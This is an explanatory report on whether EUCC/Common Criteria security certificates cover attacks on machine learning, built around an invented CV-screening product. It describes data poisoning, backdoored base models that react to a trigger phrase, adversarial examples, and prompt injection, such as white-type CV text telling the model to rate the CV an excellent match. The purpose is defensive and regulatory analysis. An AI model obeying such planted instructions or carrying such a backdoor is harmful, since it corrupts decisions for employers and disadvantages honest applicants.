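# Whether Conventional Software Security Certification Covers Attacks on Machine Learning

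## What a security certificate attests and how machine learning is attacked

A security certificate for an IT product is a formal statement that an independent laboratory checked certain claims about the product and that a certification body reviewed and accepted the laboratory's work. Buyers rely on these certificates for firewalls, operating systems, smart cards and other products whose security they cannot easily test themselves. Certification schemes were developed for ordinary software and hardware. In a product built on machine learning, much of the behaviour comes from data rather than written rules, and an attacker can exploit the data, the inputs or the learned parameters. Whether a certificate covers such attacks depends on what the laboratory checked.

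The claims are in a document called the security target, which states what the product protects, against which threats and by what means. Under EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme, the applicant may write its own security target or base it on a protection profile, a reusable set of security requirements for one type of product. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which created the scheme, rules out self-assessment. A laboratory evaluates the product, and the certification body may issue a certificate only once it has reviewed the results without objection. The certificate or the accompanying report must also make clear whether the target of evaluation, meaning what the evaluators examined, is the whole product or only parts of it.

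A certificate therefore covers only the claims in the product's security target. A laboratory that finds a product's encryption sound has not established how the product reacts to a doctored document, unless the security target contains a claim on that point. This limit is intentional. *Common Criteria* (1998), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the security target as the basis on which all parties agree what security a product offers. Buyers can learn what the laboratory tested by reading the security target, but not from the mark on the packaging alone, because the EUCC mark shows an assurance level and a certificate number and leaves the claims to a linked web page.

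The Common Criteria, the international standard ISO/IEC 15408, began as a merger of national rulebooks. The US National Security Agency wrote the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in the early 1980s. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom followed with joint European criteria in 1991, and Canada with its own in 1993. According to the *Common Criteria* bulletin, the seven organisations responsible for the European and North American criteria began aligning them in June 1993 so that each country would accept the others' evaluations. The result became an ISO standard in 1999. EUCC is a voluntary scheme that applies the same standard across the EU. Certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) published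 an amendment to the scheme that December. The European Commission's *EU cybersecurity certification framework* page includes routers, databases, operating systems and biometric systems in its list of product types, but does not list AI systems as a separate type. However, the list is open-ended and many biometric systems contain a learned model, so machine learning is not new to certified products.

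### A CV-screening product

The product, vendor and certificate in this example are invented. A vendor sells software that reads and ranks job applications. The vendor built it by downloading an open-weight language model, one whose developer publishes the learned numbers for anyone to use, and training it further on several years of past applications and the recruiters' decisions. Employers install the software on their own servers.

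When a CV arrives, a file reader turns it into plain text. The software fetches the job description and the employer's selection criteria from a document store, joins them to the CV and fixed instructions from the vendor, and passes the combined text to the model. The model returns a score and a short summary. Recruiters log in through a web page to see the ranking, and the employer's IT staff administer the server. Applicants never log in, but they write the CVs that the model reads.

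The vendor holds an EUCC certificate at "substantial", the lower of the scheme's two assurance levels. The security target claims that only authorised staff can log in, that the software encrypts stored CVs, and that a log records who viewed or changed what, but it contains no claim about the scores. An employer considering the software, which the EU's AI Act would class as high-risk, wants to know how much assurance the certificate gives against someone deliberately corrupting the ranking.

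### Where an attacker can reach a model

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input to compute an output. A training program, rather than a person, sets the parameters by repeatedly comparing the model's outputs with examples and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of material, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed while the application sends text to the model and receives text back.

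An attacker can therefore interfere in four places: the training data, the pre-trained components a developer takes from someone else, the inputs to the finished system, and the files or memory that hold the parameters.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's vocabulary for these attacks. It separates predictive systems, which classify or estimate, from generative systems, which produce text or images, and it sorts attacks by the stage of the life cycle, the attacker's goal, what the attacker controls and how much the attacker knows. The CV-screening product fits both categories of system, since it uses a generative model for a predictive job. The taxonomy calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system and black-box if the attacker can only send queries. An attacker on this product starts somewhere between the two,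 because anyone can download the vendor's base model and practise on it. NIST plans to update the taxonomy as attacks develop, but the March 2025 edition is still current.

### The classes of attack

Data poisoning is an attempt to change a model's behaviour by manipulating the data it learns from or retrieves. Training data collected from across the web is vulnerable because no single party controls all of it. Publishers of large datasets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace what they serve. Vassilev and colleagues apply the term only to training data and discuss tampering with a retrieval store under prompt injection.

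Model poisoning is tampering with a pre-trained component that someone then uses to build a system. For example, an attacker might publish an altered copy of a popular model for developers to download. NIST also uses the term for malicious updates from participants who train a model jointly, and for malicious code that a supplier adds to a model.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker can plant one through poisoned data or a poisoned model. In the first such attack, published in 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels on those images. The classifier learned to assign the attacker's label to any picture with the patch. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted through fine-tuning by downstream users and through additional safety training, so the CV vendor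 cannot assume that its own fine-tuning removed any backdoors in the model it downloaded.

An adversarial example is an input slightly altered to make a model give a wrong output. The best-known examples are images with changes too small for a person to notice. Text is harder to attack because words can't be changed by tiny amounts and the text has to keep its meaning. An attacker with no inside knowledge can search for such inputs by querying a classifier, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

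Prompt injection places instructions in a model's input, directly or inside a document the model reads, to divert the model from its intended use. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is supposed to process as one stream of text. In the indirect form, a third party plants the instructions and the legitimate user is harmed. A job applicant attempts this against a recruiter by adding a line in white type to a CV that tells the recruiter's model to rate the CV as an excellent match.

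Model extraction is copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. A copy that performs about as well on the same task may serve the attacker's purpose, even if it doesn't match the original exactly. Attackers can also recover some of the real parameters. Carlini and colleagues, whose work the taxonomy cites, used queries to derive one layer of commercial language models, up to mathematical symmetries.

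Weight theft means stealing the files or memory contents that hold a model's parameters. The NIST taxonomy has no separate entry for it. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity, and copying a file from a badly protected server is such an attack.

The taxonomy has further classes, among them attacks that recover training data from a model, which would concern the past applicants whose files the vendor used. For corrupting or copying the CV-screening model, the routes are these:

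| Place | In the CV-screening product | Who might reach it | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past applications and decisions; the web text behind the base model | Past applicants, data suppliers, owners of web pages | Data poisoning, backdoors |
| Pre-trained components | The downloaded language model | Its publisher, or anyone who tampers with a copy | Model poisoning, backdoors |
| Inputs | CVs; job descriptions and criteria in the document store | Applicants, recruiters, staff who can edit the store | Adversarial examples, prompt injection, poisoning of retrieved data, model extraction |
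| Stored parameters | Model files and memory on the employer's server | Administrators, intruders | Weight theft |

### Faults in code and learned behaviour

An ordinary vulnerability is a fault in code or design. Suppose the login page of the CV-screening product accepts an expired session. A tester can reproduce the fault, a programmer can find and correct the lines responsible, and the tester can confirm the fix. Design faults can take longer to fix, but someone can still locate them. Conventional evaluation, which examines a product's code, hardware, documents and development process, suits such faults.

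A backdoor in the language model does not fit that pattern because it lies in the parameters, which a reviewer cannot read like source code. Every line of the program that combines the text with the parameters and returns a score may be correct. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights as they can often audit open-source software, and that detecting a poisoned model requires new methods alongside ordinary vulnerability scanning of model files. A developer who suspects a backdoor has no faulty line to replace, but can retrain the model or prune parts of it and then measure again.

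Even a model trained on clean data, with no tampering, can be vulnerable to adversarial examples. One explanation Vassilev and colleagues report is that models rely on features of the data that do not match human perception. An inspector looking for a fault introduced by mistake or malice would not find one.

Prompt injection is the closest of these attacks to a familiar software problem. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Both attacks are possible because data and instructions share a channel. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but the language model in the CV-screening product has to read the applicant's text to judge it. Developers can mark untrusted text, filter it, or train a model to give priority to trusted instructions.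 These measures lower the risk without removing it, and Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that an injection may succeed. They also note that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on, so confidence in a defence comes mostly from trying to break it.

Code and learned behaviour are not completely separate. An attacker who controls the training code can interfere with the random numbers it uses, which alters the learned parameters and makes the finished model less accurate on chosen categories. Parameters can in principle be inspected, and researchers are trying to locate backdoors by studying models' internal workings, but current methods are less dependable than a code review.

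Some attacks on AI products, however, exploit only ordinary software flaws. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes malicious model files that exploit Pickle, a Python format for saving data. Loading a Pickle file can run any code its author put inside. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public repository for models, and others were still turning up a year later despite new protective measures. The flaw is in how the software opens a file and doesn't depend on what the model learned. The defences are conventional: a safe loading mode, a digital signature, a test in an isolated environment. If the CV-screening product's file loader fell within the target of evaluation, a competent laboratory would have good reason to examine it.

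Other cases mix the two, with a prompt triggering a flaw in the surrounding program. LangChain, a framework that connects language models to other software, had an arithmetic component that passed text to a Python function that executes code, so a suitable prompt could run arbitrary code on the machine. The flaw received an entry in the public vulnerability database like any other software flaw.

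Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, argue that traditional security assessments often fail to address the risks specific to AI systems. They base this on cases and experience, and do not measure how often it happens. They also argue that an attacker who already has access to a system will often find it more practical to attack the software and files around a model than to use the mathematical attacks in the research literature. If they are right, the CV vendor's certified login also helps protect the model, because it helps keep outsiders off the server that stores the model files. It does not protect against the applicant who used white type, because that CV arrives by the normal route. The applicant can rig the ranking without breaking the login or the encryption, and the audit log will correctly record that a recruiter opened it.

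An attack's name does not reliably show which side of the line it falls on. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists tampered weights and unsafe model code together as packaging and supply risks, and NIST's term "model poisoning" also covers both. Suppose the CV vendor had downloaded one of two altered copies of its base model. One copy runs a hidden script as soon as the software loads it, and a review of the loading code could catch the weakness that allows this. The other contains no script but gives a top score to any CV with a particular phrase in it, which the same review would not detect.

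## Reading a certificate to see what was evaluated

To find out whether a laboratory examined the loading code, the model or neither, an employer can consult up to four documents: the certificate, the certification report, the security target and, if the vendor used one, the protection profile. The certificate is the shortest and least informative, and the security target contains most of the answers.

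Each document cites an edition of the Common Criteria. The newest is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), published in May 2026. The European Commission's EUCC rules still refer to the 2022 edition, and certification bodies may also issue certificates under the 2008 and 2009 editions until the end of 2027. The differences between the 2022 and 2026 editions hardly affect a buyer, since those ISO/IEC lists are mostly corrections and revisions to terminology and the rules for combining protection profiles. The 2022 text is free to read as Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022), and Common Criteria (2025) confirms that its content matches ISO's 2022 version.

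### From the certificate to the protection profile

An EUCC certificate gives the product's name, type and version, the holder, the laboratory, the certification body, the assurance level and the period of validity, which is normally at most five years. It also lists the assurance components, which are the standard sets of checks the evaluators carried out, but it does not have to name any threats.

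The certification body writes the certification report from the laboratory's unpublished account of the evaluation. Under the December 2025 amendment to the scheme, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), the report must list every evaluated component with its version number, the tested configuration, and the assumptions about how customers will use the product. It must also describe threats that the evaluated security functions do not counter, "if deemed relevant for a potential ICT product user". A certification body could use this entry to warn employers that applicants may be able to manipulate the CV ranking. But the condition leaves room for judgment, so the absence of a warning is not evidence that the product resists manipulation. Reports from before the amendment took effect did not need this entry.

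The same amendment obliges ENISA to publish the security target behind each EUCC certificate, at least in English. Vendors may remove proprietary detail from the published version, but not the security objectives, the security requirements, or any threats and assumptions that a reader needs to understand the scope. They may shorten the description of the target of evaluation, where a buyer would first look for the model. If the published text leaves the boundary unclear, the employer should ask the vendor for the full security target.

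*Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers* (Persson, 2024), a set of slides from the evaluation laboratory atsec, outlines the order of a security target. It opens with a description of the target of evaluation. The security problem definition comes next and contains the threats, the organisation's security policies and the assumptions. The security objectives follow, divided into those for the product and those for its surroundings. The functional requirements turn the product's objectives into precise claims in standard wording, and the assurance requirements list the checks that evaluators must make.

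Common Criteria defines a threat as an adverse action by an agent on an asset. For the CV-screening product, a relevant threat would be an applicant (the agent) hiding instructions in a CV (the action) to manipulate the ranking (the asset). The standard does not require the vendor to list this threat. It treats the security problem definition as "axiomatic", which means that evaluators start from the vendor's list of threats and do not examine how the vendor arrived at it. They check whether the product counters the listed threats, so a product can pass even if the vendor overlooked an attack or chose not to mention it.

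A protection profile reduces that freedom because a group of buyers, vendors or authorities has usually agreed on the threats for a whole type of product. The European Commission recommends profiles under EUCC for smart cards, passports, payment terminals, tachographs and similar devices, but none for AI systems. In March 2026, a workshop agenda from the Common Criteria users' forum (CCUF, 2026) still listed AI as an emerging area for a potential new technical community, the kind of group that writes such profiles. The vendor of a CV-screening product has therefore probably written its own list of threats.

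| | Certificate | Certification report | Security target | Protection profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Product name and version, sometimes the scope | Evaluated components and their versions | Introduction | Type of product only |
| Assets | No entry required | No separate entry required | Security problem definition | Same place, for the product type |
| Threats | No entry required | Relevant threats that the product does not counter | Security problem definition | Same place, for the product type |
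| Assumptions | No entry required | Assumptions and clarification of scope | Security problem definition | Same place, for the product type |

### What evaluators do with a model in front of them

The standard groups the evaluators' work into assurance classes. Part 3 of the 2026 edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) has one class for the security target itself and five for the product. How far an evaluator goes in each class depends on the package of components the vendor chose. The standard packages run from EAL1, the lightest, to EAL7.

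Evaluators begin the product work by checking that the vendor's design documents describe the product's interfaces and, in all but the lightest package, its internal structure. A language model would probably appear there as one box with text going in and a score coming out. Persson's table of the packages shows that source code review starts only at EAL4, and even then the review would cover the program that loads and runs the model. An evaluator could confirm that the program opens the right weights file, but could not review the weights like code. Evaluators would not consider the training data unless the vendor chose to document it as part of the design.

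For the guidance class, evaluators check that an administrator who follows the manuals ends up with a secure installation. The manual for the CV-screening product might include instructions to restrict who can edit the selection criteria in the document store and never to replace the model file. These precautions are useful, and an evaluator can judge whether they are clear. The manual would not need to cover the training data unless employers could fine-tune the model themselves.

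Evaluators come closest to examining the training data in the class on the product's life cycle. They check that the vendor gives each item in the product a unique version and controls changes to it, and in the packages from EAL3 upwards they also check the security of the developers' workplace. If the vendor keeps the weights and the fine-tuning data under the same control as its code, an evaluator can confirm that the vendor knows which data produced which model and who could alter either. That gives some protection against a dishonest employee, but none against a poisoned example that arrived as an ordinary past application, because the system would store and version that file too. The vendor also has no records to show for the base model's training data, which it never held.

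In functional testing, evaluators repeat a sample of the vendor's tests and devise their own to check that the security functions behave as the vendor specified. A tester might upload a CV to check that the software encrypts it and logs who opened it. The model would also score the CV, but the tester would have no requirement to check the score against.

Vulnerability analysis is the class in which evaluators act as attackers. They search public sources for known weaknesses, study the product for new ones and then try to exploit what they find. For software, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2012) directs them to two public catalogues, one of common weaknesses and one of common attack patterns. Vulnerability analysis is the only class in which an evaluator might try white type in a CV. Common Criteria defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can use to violate the product's security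 functional requirements. If no requirement concerns the scores, a trick that moves an unqualified applicant to the top of the list is not a vulnerability, and the laboratory could correctly pass the product. A conscientious evaluator might still get the finding mentioned in the certification report's optional part for comments and shortcomings.

The standard treats cryptography similarly. ISO/IEC excludes the inherent quality of cryptographic algorithms from the criteria and leaves any assessment of their mathematics to the individual scheme. Evaluators check that a product implements an algorithm correctly and uses it properly, and rely on cryptographers for the algorithm's strength. They could treat a model the same way and confirm that the product runs it as designed. But buyers can look up decades of public analysis of a standard cipher, while nobody outside the vendor is likely to have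 studied this fine-tuned model.

### Fixed tests and open-ended attacks

Evaluations differ in how much they leave to the evaluator's initiative. In a specification-based evaluation, a protection profile sets the requirements in advance, and often the tests that the evaluator carries out. This makes results easy to compare between products and laboratories. The US scheme largely works this way and requires "exact conformance", which means that a security target may contain only requirements that the profile provides for. A vendor that wanted to add a claim about manipulated inputs would have to wait for a revised profile that allowed it.

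An attack-based evaluation gives the laboratory a goal and a level of effort instead of a fixed list of tests. The evaluator looks for any way an attacker of the stated ability could violate the product's security claims. This suits new kinds of attack better, because nobody needs to have written a test for them beforehand, but it depends more on the evaluator's skill. A laboratory that specialises in smart cards may have no one who knows how to attack a language model. EUCC always includes some attack-based work, because the European Commission requires at least a vulnerability assessment and independent functional testing for every product.

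The depth of the vulnerability analysis also determines the EUCC assurance level. The standard has five components for this analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. Each is based on an attacker with a certain attack potential, which is a score for the effort an attack needs.

| EUCC level | Component | Name in the standard | Attack potential the product should resist | Lightest package that includes it |
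|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | AVA_VAN.1 | Vulnerability survey | Basic | EAL1 |
| Substantial | AVA_VAN.2 | Vulnerability analysis | Basic | EAL2 |
| High | AVA_VAN.3 | Focused vulnerability analysis | Enhanced-Basic | EAL4 |
| High | AVA_VAN.4 | Methodical vulnerability analysis | Moderate | EAL5 |
| High | AVA_VAN.5 | Advanced methodical vulnerability analysis | High | EAL6 |

In a survey, the evaluator mostly relies on public information about the product and others like it. From AVA_VAN.2 upwards, the evaluator also searches the design documents for unpublished weaknesses. The two deepest components are in practice for specialised hardware. The European Commission allows them only for smart cards and similar devices, hardware with tamper-resistant casings, products under certain listed profiles, and exceptional cases that a national authority approves. A vendor of CV-screening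 software could realistically aim for AVA_VAN.3.

The vendor in the example has a certificate at "substantial", so its evaluators assumed an attacker of Basic ability and may not have read any source code. According to FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the national certification body, an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation would not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. That limit could exclude some of the more laborious attacks on models, but not the applicant's white type, which takes a word processor and a few minutes. An evaluation at "high" would have examined the login, the encryption and the log more closely, but the applicant's trick would still not have violated any claim.

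According to a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union, applicants for an EUCC certificate should document the intended use and its risks so that assessors can judge whether the chosen level is suitable. Assessors might well question the level chosen for software that decides who gets a job interview. Their questions would concern how deeply to examine the claims, and it is less clear that they could insist on new claims.

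### An accurate certificate and an unexamined model

There are three ways in which the CV vendor's certificate could be entirely correct and still give an employer no assurance about the ranking.

The model may lie outside the boundary of the evaluation. For example, a vendor might define the target of evaluation as the web pages, user accounts, encryption and log, while the model runs next to them as a separate service. Common Criteria calls everything outside the boundary the operational environment, even if the vendor ships it in the same package. Evaluators do not examine this environment and assume that it behaves as the security target specifies. A vendor may have only part of a product evaluated, on the sole condition that nobody presents this as an evaluation of the whole product.

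A vendor can choose this boundary for practical reasons rather than to avoid scrutiny. Persson advises developers to be pragmatic and choose a scope that makes the evaluation both meaningful and feasible, and gives the availability of source code as an example of what makes it feasible. A vendor that uses a downloaded model does not have the training data, and usually does not have the training code, so it cannot give them to the laboratory.

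In the second case, the model is inside the boundary, but an assumption excludes the attack from the evaluation. The security target might state that only honest people submit documents. Evaluators accept assumptions without testing them. However, Common Criteria allows assumptions only about the environment, not about the behaviour of the target of evaluation, and the evaluation of the security target should help to expose unrealistic ones. A competent evaluator should therefore reject an assumption that the model cannot be misled, and should object to the one about honest applicants because the product exists to read documents from strangers. An assumption that the employer accepts CVs only through its official application page would probably pass, but it would not prevent the white-type attack, because dishonest applicants use the official page too.

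The third possibility is that the model is inside the boundary and no assumption mentions it, but the vendor has made no claim about the scores. The CV vendor's security target is an example.

Narrow scope of this kind predates machine learning. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a network camera with a Norwegian certificate, SERTIT-115. Its certification report included the assumption that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the camera's local network, so the evaluators probably never tested the network interface, which is how most attackers would reach such a camera. The paper also cites Shapiro's analysis of a version of Windows that held an EAL4 certificate. The evaluators had assumed a well-managed community of users with no hostile intentions, which is not true of most offices with an internet connection.

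In a biometric product, a vendor can also separate out the recognition function and evaluate it on its own. Common Criteria gives the example of a family of authentication devices. One protection profile covers the device but excludes the matching function, and separate modules cover different kinds of matching, each with its own assurance requirements. In many such devices the matching function is a learned model. A buyer would need to check which module the certificate names and what it requires of the matching function.

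An employer could put these questions to the CV vendor's security target:

- Does the description of the target of evaluation include the model file, with a version or checksum, or only the program that calls it?
- Does the boundary also take in the file reader and the document store? A flaw in either could let an attacker reach the model's input or the server.
- Are the scores and the ranking among the assets, or only the stored CVs?
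- Does any threat have an applicant, a data supplier or the publisher of the base model as its agent? A list that contains only "unauthorised users" leaves out the people who can affect the ranking without logging in.
- Do any assumptions concern the content of CVs, the origin of the model, or the staff who edit the selection criteria?
- Which security objectives fall on the employer? These are jobs that the employer must do, and no one has evaluated whether it does them.
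- Does any functional requirement concern the scores? If none does, the evaluators had nothing to test them against, whatever the other answers are.
- Which model was installed during the tests? EUCC holders undertake to sell only products identical to the certified one, and a newly fine-tuned model may count as a change.

In the new edition of the standard, ISO/IEC likewise warns that irrelevant security properties or unsuitable methods can lead to "meaningless evaluation results", and asks purchasers to consider whether the evaluated properties fit their own situation.

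### How well certification works against ordinary flaws

Even if the certificate covers only the login, the encryption and the log, an employer may want to know how much assurance it gives for those. Janovsky and colleagues at Masaryk University ran the largest analysis of this question. They collected the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates, converted them to text, and matched product names, vendors and versions with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known software flaws. Two of the researchers checked the matches for a random sample of 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

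The researchers linked 3,114 vulnerabilities to 362 certified products, about 7% of the total. The true share is certainly higher, because the method found a product record for only 684 certificates and smart card makers rarely report flaws to the database. The researchers therefore left smart cards out of most of the analysis. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date. The other 41% were already public by then, although the documents usually do not show whether the vendor had patched them.

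The most common weaknesses were buffer overflows (892 vulnerabilities), poor input checking (487) and exposure of sensitive information (349). Open-source projects have much the same weaknesses, so certified products seem to have the usual kinds of flaw. The researchers also compared the depth of each evaluation with the number and average severity of the vulnerabilities found while the certificate was valid. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The depth of vulnerability analysis had a correlation of −0.34 with severity but only −0.08 with the number of vulnerabilities. The overall EAL had a correlation of −0.28 with severity and no detectable relationship with the number.

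Many statisticians would call a correlation of this size weak to moderate, though Janovsky and colleagues call the link with severity strong. The correlation also does not prove that the evaluation caused the improvement, because vendors who pay for a deeper evaluation may already be more careful, and may sell different kinds of product. The matching also adds some noise, because it treats every part of a product as if the evaluators had examined it. Even so, one would expect this pattern if close scrutiny removed some of the worst faults in code and design, so it is reasonable evidence in favour of the CV vendor's certified login.

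The study provides no comparable evidence about learned behaviour, because it counts entries in a vulnerability database, and a backdoor in a model's weights would appear there only if someone had discovered it and filed an entry. One of its case studies is still relevant to anyone who builds on a downloaded model. ROCA, a flaw in how certain Infineon chips generated encryption keys, affected products certified at high assurance levels. The researchers' software linked the flaw directly to 16 certificates and found another 119 that referred to those, so a single faulty component may have weakened many products whose makers had relied on its certificate. A popular base model, which usually has no certificate, could spread a fault in the same way.

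Janovsky and colleagues also point out that vendors pay the laboratories that evaluate them, which gives the laboratories a reason to be lenient. Outsiders can rarely check whether they were, because their test steps and detailed results are usually confidential.

### Other certificates a vendor may offer

A vendor with no Common Criteria certificate, or a disappointing one, may show a different document instead. Only some of the common alternatives apply to the product that the employer would install.

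| Document | What it applies to | What the assessor checks | In the CV-screening case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 validation | A cryptographic module | Encryption functions, handling of keys, self-tests | The component that encrypts stored CVs |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | An organisation's system for managing information security | Whether the organisation assesses its risks and maintains controls | The vendor's company, or the part of it in scope |
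| SOC 2 report | A service provider's controls | An auditor's opinion on their design and, in a Type 2 report, on how they worked over a period | Any service the vendor hosts, but not the copy on the employer's server |
| IEC 62443 certificate | Industrial control products and systems, and the way suppliers develop them | Security functions or development practices, depending on the part of the standard | Unlikely to apply to office software |

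None of the four requires anyone to attack a model. ISO/IEC 27001 may be the most relevant to the training data, because a vendor that lists its fine-tuning data as an asset would have to consider who can change it. An employer can ask for the certificate's scope and list of controls to find out whether the team that trains the model is included. A well-run security management system makes it harder to tamper with data on the vendor's servers, but it does not reveal whether a job application received three years ago was written to mislead the model.

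## Establishing what a certificate counts for under EU law

A certificate can have a legal effect beyond what the laboratory tested. Under a "presumption of conformity" in the EU's AI Act, the vendor of a high-risk system can sometimes rely on a certificate or declaration made under another law instead of separately proving that the system is secure. The CV vendor could truthfully tell an employer that its product holds an EU cybersecurity certificate, and the employer might wrongly conclude from the present certificate that the product meets the AI Act's rules on attacks.

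### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life cycle. The cybersecurity requirement is in paragraph 5. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* page, on the European Commission's help site for the law, a system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The vendor's measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must also prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on weaknesses specific to AI, of which the paragraph lists five kinds:

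| Term in Article 15(5) | Meaning | In the CV-screening product |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the training data | Planted applications among the vendor's past cases |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating pre-trained components used in training | A tampered copy of the base model |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | A CV reworded until the score rises |
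| Confidentiality attacks | No definition in the article | Copying the model, or recovering past applicants' data from it |
| Model flaws | No definition in the article | Unclear |

The list does not name prompt injection, but a CV with hidden instructions still fits the description of an input designed to make the model err, and it is in any case an attempt to alter the output. The applicant is also arguably "unauthorised". A vendor might object that the employer invited the CV, but the employer did not invite applicants to set their own scores. If an invitation to submit something made someone authorised, the requirement would also exclude most adversarial examples, which the same paragraph names.

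The meaning of "model flaws" is less clear. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compare the Act's terms with those used in machine learning research and find no established equivalent for this one. In software, a flaw usually means a coding mistake, whereas the other attacks on the list work against a model that functions as designed. They suggest reading the term as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit a weakness specific to AI.

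They also propose treating a weakness as specific to AI if replacing the model with hand-written rules would remove it. By this test, an instruction in white type is specific to AI because a program that only counts keywords would ignore it, but a block of keywords in white type is not, because it would work on that program too. The vendor must address both under the general duty to withstand manipulation, but only the instruction falls under the more detailed list.

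Article 15 of the Act allows some remaining risk because, as Nolte and colleagues point out, nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers adapt to defences. The appropriate level of protection depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. A single successful attack on the CV-screening product would therefore not prove that the vendor had broken the law, but a trick that any applicant could copy from a web page would be hard to defend as an acceptable risk.

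### Where robustness ends and cybersecurity begins

Both routes described below give a presumption of conformity only with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The vendor must still show accuracy and robustness separately, so which failures the presumption covers depends on where the line between robustness and cybersecurity is drawn.

Nolte and colleagues distinguish paragraphs 4 and 5 by intention. Paragraph 4, on robustness, covers errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise by accident when a system is in use. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attempts to interfere with the system. Machine learning researchers use "adversarial robustness" to mean resistance to deliberately manipulated inputs, but that property falls under cybersecurity in the Act. What researchers call natural robustness, such as coping with noisy data or with inputs unlike those in training, falls under robustness.

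The drafting history supports this reading. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds treated resilience to attack as part of technical robustness, as did a Commission white paper in 2020. The Commission's first draft of the Act moved resilience to attack under cybersecurity. One recital (an explanatory paragraph before the Act's articles) still describes resistance to manipulation as technical robustness. Nolte and colleagues think this is a remnant of the earlier approach.

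On this reading, a presumption could cover every attack in the table above, provided the underlying certificate or declaration does. It could not cover accidental cases of the same failure. Suppose an applicant uses a downloaded CV template that contains invisible sample text describing an ideal candidate. The text raises the model's score, just as it would if the applicant had added it to cheat. Because the applicant meant no harm, this is a matter of robustness, and the vendor must deal with it whatever certificate it holds. In practice, one test could cover both cases, because the model receives the same text.

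The two paragraphs also set different standards, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidental errors but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that vendors have more control over the causes of accidental errors, which would justify the stricter wording.

The Cybersecurity Act, the 2019 law under which the Commission created EUCC, defines cybersecurity more broadly than the AI Act does and includes accidental threats. Nolte and colleagues argue that the AI Act's reliance on certificates under that law suggests the broader definition should apply, which conflicts with the AI Act's own division between robustness and cybersecurity. If they are right, a certificate that covered accidental failures might also support a claim about robustness. But the presumption of conformity covers "the cybersecurity requirements set out in Article 15", which more naturally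 means paragraph 5 than everything the Cybersecurity Act calls cybersecurity, so a vendor would be unwise to rely on the broader definition.

### A certificate under the Cybersecurity Act

Article 42(2) of the AI Act contains the older of the two routes. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42* page, the law presumes that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate or statement of conformity under a Cybersecurity Act scheme whose references have been published in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only "in so far as" the certificate or statement, or parts of it, cover those requirements.

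EUCC does not allow a statement of conformity, which is a vendor's own assessment, so only a certificate is relevant to the CV vendor. The login, encryption and audit log that its certificate covers relate to part of Article 15(5), because an intruder who got past the login could alter the model's outputs or copy the model files. The vendor could argue for a presumption about that route of attack, but not about poisoned training data, a backdoored base model or a manipulated CV, because the security target contains no claim about any of them.

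The words "in so far as" therefore make the legal analysis depend on the security target. An employer who has already checked which assets and threats the security target lists has completed most of that analysis. If the model lies outside the target of evaluation, the vendor may be unable to claim the presumption at all. It applies only to AI systems "that have been certified", and a certificate for the web pages and user accounts around a model arguably does not certify the AI system.

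The Official Journal condition may block this route altogether for now. The text on the AI Act Service Desk page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, names no scheme, but the page is not a register of schemes, and the Commission may have named one elsewhere. A vendor that claims the presumption should be able to provide the Official Journal reference. Until it does, an employer should assume that no scheme qualifies.

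The publication condition is more plausibly read as requiring the Commission to publish a reference to the scheme for the purposes of the AI Act, as it does for harmonised standards. A vendor could argue that the EUCC regulation's appearance in the Official Journal in 2024 is sufficient. The wording does not quite exclude this, but it would make the condition almost pointless, since the Commission creates these schemes through legal acts that appear there anyway. The dispute hardly matters for the CV vendor, because its certificate's scope is so narrow.

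### A declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act

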